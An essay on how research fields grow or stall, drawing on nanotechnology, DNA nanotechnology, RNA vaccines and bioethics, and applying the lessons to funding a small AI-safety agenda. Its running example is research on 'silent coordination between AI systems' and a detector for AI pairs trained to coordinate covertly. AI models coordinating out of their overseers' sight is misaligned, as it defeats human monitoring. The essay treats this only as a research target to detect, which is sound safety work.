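According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of supporters, the first known attempt at a comprehensive experimental plan came in 2025, 39 years after Drexler's popular book. Drexler now prefers the name "atomically precise manufacturing" for a more carefully defined version of his proposal. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) observes that the literature on the subject still concentrates on its most futuristic form.

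Muehlhauser was very uncertain that any of these choices made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small because nobody can revive frozen people or build the machines Drexler proposed. A separate Open Philanthropy investigation found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible. Richard Jones, a physicist interviewed for it, attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science. Drexler partly agrees. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design proved "remarkably difficult" and that AI has only recently removed the obstacle. If so, better relations with chemists in 1986 would not have produced a molecular factory by 2006.

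### What large money did to nanotechnology

In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme to fund research on matter at very small scales. Its planners largely ignored Drexler. The programme mostly supported chemistry and materials science, which now make up most of what people call nanotechnology. By 2015 its annual budget was more than $1.5 billion, but there was no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, about 1/1,800 of the programme's 2015 budget.

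Drexler says that others "hijacked" the word "nanotechnology" to fund research on new materials. A more neutral name for this is relabelling. When a funder offers a lot of money under a new name, researchers can use that name to describe the work they already do. Rewriting a project description takes an afternoon and is far easier than changing topic, which Myers found to be expensive even for a small move.

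Suppose a funder offered $10 million a year for research on "silent coordination between AI systems". The six people who now write about it could use about $720,000 at the physicist's rate. The other 93% would go to newcomers, many of them with better publication records and existing projects on pricing algorithms or robot teams. Within a few years the newcomers would be reviewing applications, and they would prefer work like their own. They would also have a reason to distance themselves from the original six, since an embarrassing association could threaten everyone's funding.

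In 2003, Congress was preparing a law to expand nanotechnology spending. One version of the bill required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. A 2004 New Atlantis article sympathetic to Drexler reported that the final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, admitted that the group had asked a senator's staff to remove the original study. Meanwhile, a congressman was promoting the law by promising "an age of self-replication", which was much closer to Drexler's vision than to nanotechnology products such as stain-resistant trousers.

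A National Academies panel eventually spent four pages on the question. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could reliably predict from them how fast or accurate such systems would be. The panel recommended paying for experiments that would connect the theory to something real, which would have been a sensible use of a small part of the budget.

Taxpayers may still have benefited from the relabelling, because research on new materials was feasible and Drexler's machines may not be. We also can't tell from these accounts how much of the money went to projects that would have existed anyway. But the relabelling made the original question harder to fund, because it looked as though someone was already funding it. A donor who measured neglect by searching for "nanotechnology" would have found $1.5 billion a year in funding.

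A funder can make it harder for applicants to relabel existing projects by specifying a result in its call, not just a subject. "Find the pairs of AI systems that an engineer trained to coordinate" is harder to fit to an existing project than "study coordination". The funder can also ask applicants what they will do if they don't get the grant. If most of them would do the same work with other money, the funder is mostly paying for relabelling.

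### Fields that did grow

DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, began with a 1982 paper by the chemist Ned Seeman, published a year after Drexler's. According to Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Seeman spent about 20 years finding new experimental techniques and making objects that were impressive but not practically useful. By the early 2000s the tools were good enough to build walking molecules and folded shapes, and many other groups joined the field.

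Other scientists could judge Seeman's work by inspecting what he had made, without having to accept a forecast about the technology's future. But Seeman also had the easier problem, because DNA strands already stick together in predictable ways. Snodin treats Seeman's field as established in 2001, partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative began around then, so the programme that left Drexler out probably helped Seeman's field. It may also have helped Drexler indirectly, since he told a US Energy Department workshop that DNA structures were among the parts already available for atomically precise assembly (Drexler 2015).

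RNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, started well in the early 1990s. Then RNA caused extreme, deadly inflammation in animals, and many people concluded that the approach was a dead end. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman spent about a decade on the problem and in 2005 published a way to avoid the inflammation. A funder who asked experts about the field in 1998 would have heard a good reason not to fund it. The critics had identified a real obstacle, and Karikó and Weissman knew from it exactly what they had to fix.

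Bioethics grew faster, and without the goodwill of its adjacent field, medicine. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on, and philosophers and theologians took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops and published a journal, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. The new courses used a textbook by bioethicists because doctors hadn't written one.

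Muehlhauser estimates that early funders probably played a major role in the growth of bioethics for $10 million to $20 million. If those figures aren't adjusted for inflation, they would be worth very roughly $70 million to $150 million now. He also thinks the funders got lucky, because they used the usual methods just as courts, government commissions and hospitals began looking for ethical advice. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence.

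A new field can succeed even if it criticises adjacent ones. Bioethics annoyed many doctors but succeeded because courts and hospitals wanted its work. Scholars in law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, could be even ruder about neighbouring fields. A former dean of Chicago's law school recalled scholars who would study family law for six weeks and then write that everyone in it was "100 percent wrong". But they published their criticism as legal scholarship, which law professors could answer. The legal scholar Henry Manne also ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40% of US federal judges had attended one.

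### Comparing ten technologies

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to find out more systematically how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining. They counted a field as self-sustaining if it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They chose ten technologies and marked each one's origin, when someone first deliberately explored it, and its establishment, when the field became self-sustaining.

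They also recorded whether each of 29 factors was present in each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020. One was risk-tolerant funding, defined as more than about $2 million a year in today's dollars from people who accepted that the work might fail. Another was an early prototype, defined as a physical device that could do at least part of what the final technology does. A third was the absence of notable opposition from prestigious critics or the scientific establishment.

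Eight of the ten fields became established. Six took 16 to 26 years, genetic circuits took 5, and clean meat, which is meat grown from cells, took 63. Fields with fewer than 13 factors rarely became established the following year, while those with more than 20 often did. In the two decades before becoming established, fields usually gained funding, networks of researchers and a prototype, but they often lacked prestigious advocates, international competition and public familiarity.

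Snodin and Kinniment compared eight established fields with two they judged had never become established: atomically precise manufacturing and engineered negligible senescence, a programme to prevent ageing by repairing the damage it causes. At the time, one of the two had existed for 31 years and the other for 40. Both had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so money alone wasn't enough. Both lacked a prototype and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas all eight established fields had a prototype and no such opposition in the year they became established.

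### How far to trust the comparison

That perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks. If chance alone decided which two of the ten fields lacked a given factor, the probability that they were the two that failed would be 1 in 45. With 29 such factors, the probability of at least two perfect matches would be about 14%. This estimate is rough because the real factors overlap and many were missing from more than two fields.

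The choice of fields is a bigger problem. Snodin and Kinniment chose their fields already knowing how they had turned out, and had trouble finding ones that made some progress and then faded. They suspect they picked these two because they knew them through futurist and effective-altruist circles, where very ambitious and unpopular technologies may be unusually common. If two persistent chemists tried to develop something like DNA nanotechnology in 1990 and failed, probably no one wrote a history of it. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and partly because good sources were available.

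Each field's record also depends on one researcher's judgment. The same person scored the field's factors and chose its establishment year, usually after 10 to 20 hours of work, so a year in which several factors appeared may have seemed like the natural choice. *Overview*, which describes how the data were collected, says the milestones required the most subjective judgment. The researchers describe their short histories as speculative and written by non-experts.

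Opposition can also be correlated with failure without causing it. In an invented example, half of 100 young fields have an impossible central claim, and all of those fail. Scientists attack 80% of the impossible fields and 20% of the possible ones. Of the possible fields, 60% succeed, whether or not scientists attack them. Overall, only 12% of the 50 attacked fields succeed, compared with 48% of the others. A historian could easily conclude, wrongly, that the attacks had ruined dozens of promising fields.

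| Field | Early work | Relations with its neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Popular book and a paid service | Friendly in places, then hostile | Still tiny |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Theory, then a popular book | Mostly hostile | Money went to other work under its name |
| DNA nanotechnology | Two decades of experiments | No notable opposition when established | Established in 2001 |
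| RNA vaccines | Strong result, then a safety problem | Many thought it a dead end | Established in 2005 |
| Bioethics | Books, courses and advice | Annoyed many doctors | Transformed medical ethics |

The table fits the view that experiments help a field grow, but it fits equally well with the view that some problems were solvable and others weren't. A funder can't use it to estimate how much a tactful introduction to the game theorists will help.

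### Rules that are cheap enough to follow anyway

Weak evidence can still justify a precaution that has little downside. One such precaution is having something that works before seeking publicity. Clean meat got a great deal of attention from a televised tasting in 2013, but by then the burger existed and reportedly 30 laboratories were working in the field. The physicist could wait to approach journalists until the engineer has scored her method on the 100 pairs of AI systems, which would delay publicity by about a year.

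A researcher can put off seeking publicity until she has done the technical work only if she doesn't depend on publicity for income. Cryonics and nanotechnology groups relied on enthusiasts for money, so they had to keep them excited. A funder that wants researchers to do the technical work first should pay them for long enough to do it.

The funder can also maintain good relations with an adjacent field at little cost, by paying game theorists for their time and letting them help choose the test without asking them to endorse the whole agenda. The physicist can still argue that they're wrong, preferably in a paper they can respond to. If the two sides stop talking, the agenda could end up like cold fusion, where a few believers report results that outsiders ignore, or like MIRI, whose work few outsiders were equipped to judge. Bioethics did not need its neighbours' approval because others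 wanted its advice. The physicist could do without game theorists' approval only if AI companies wanted her detector, and she would still need someone to check the proofs.

The case for growing slowly depends more on the supply of supervisors than on these histories. Suppose an agenda has two competent researchers, each of whom can supervise two newcomers at a time, and half the newcomers can supervise others after two years. The agenda can support six people now and 48 in six years, and its annual cost rises from $720,000 to about $5.8 million. A funder who spent $5.8 million in the first year would support 48 people, 42 of them without a competent supervisor.

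Before each expansion, the funder should commission a critical review. American conservatives did this in 1980, when a report for the Scaife Foundation criticised nearly all of their legal organisations. Several foundations moved their money over the following years, and the newer groups won far more important cases. The report may not deserve all the credit, but even a small contribution to those wins would have been worth much more than it cost.

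Only one of the eight successful technologies became established within 15 years, so an agenda that still depends on its first funder after five years hasn't necessarily failed. But an alignment funder who expects AI systems to start supervising one another within five years can't wait 18 years for a self-sustaining field. That funder would do better to pay for a working detector before trying to build a field, even if only six people ever work on it.
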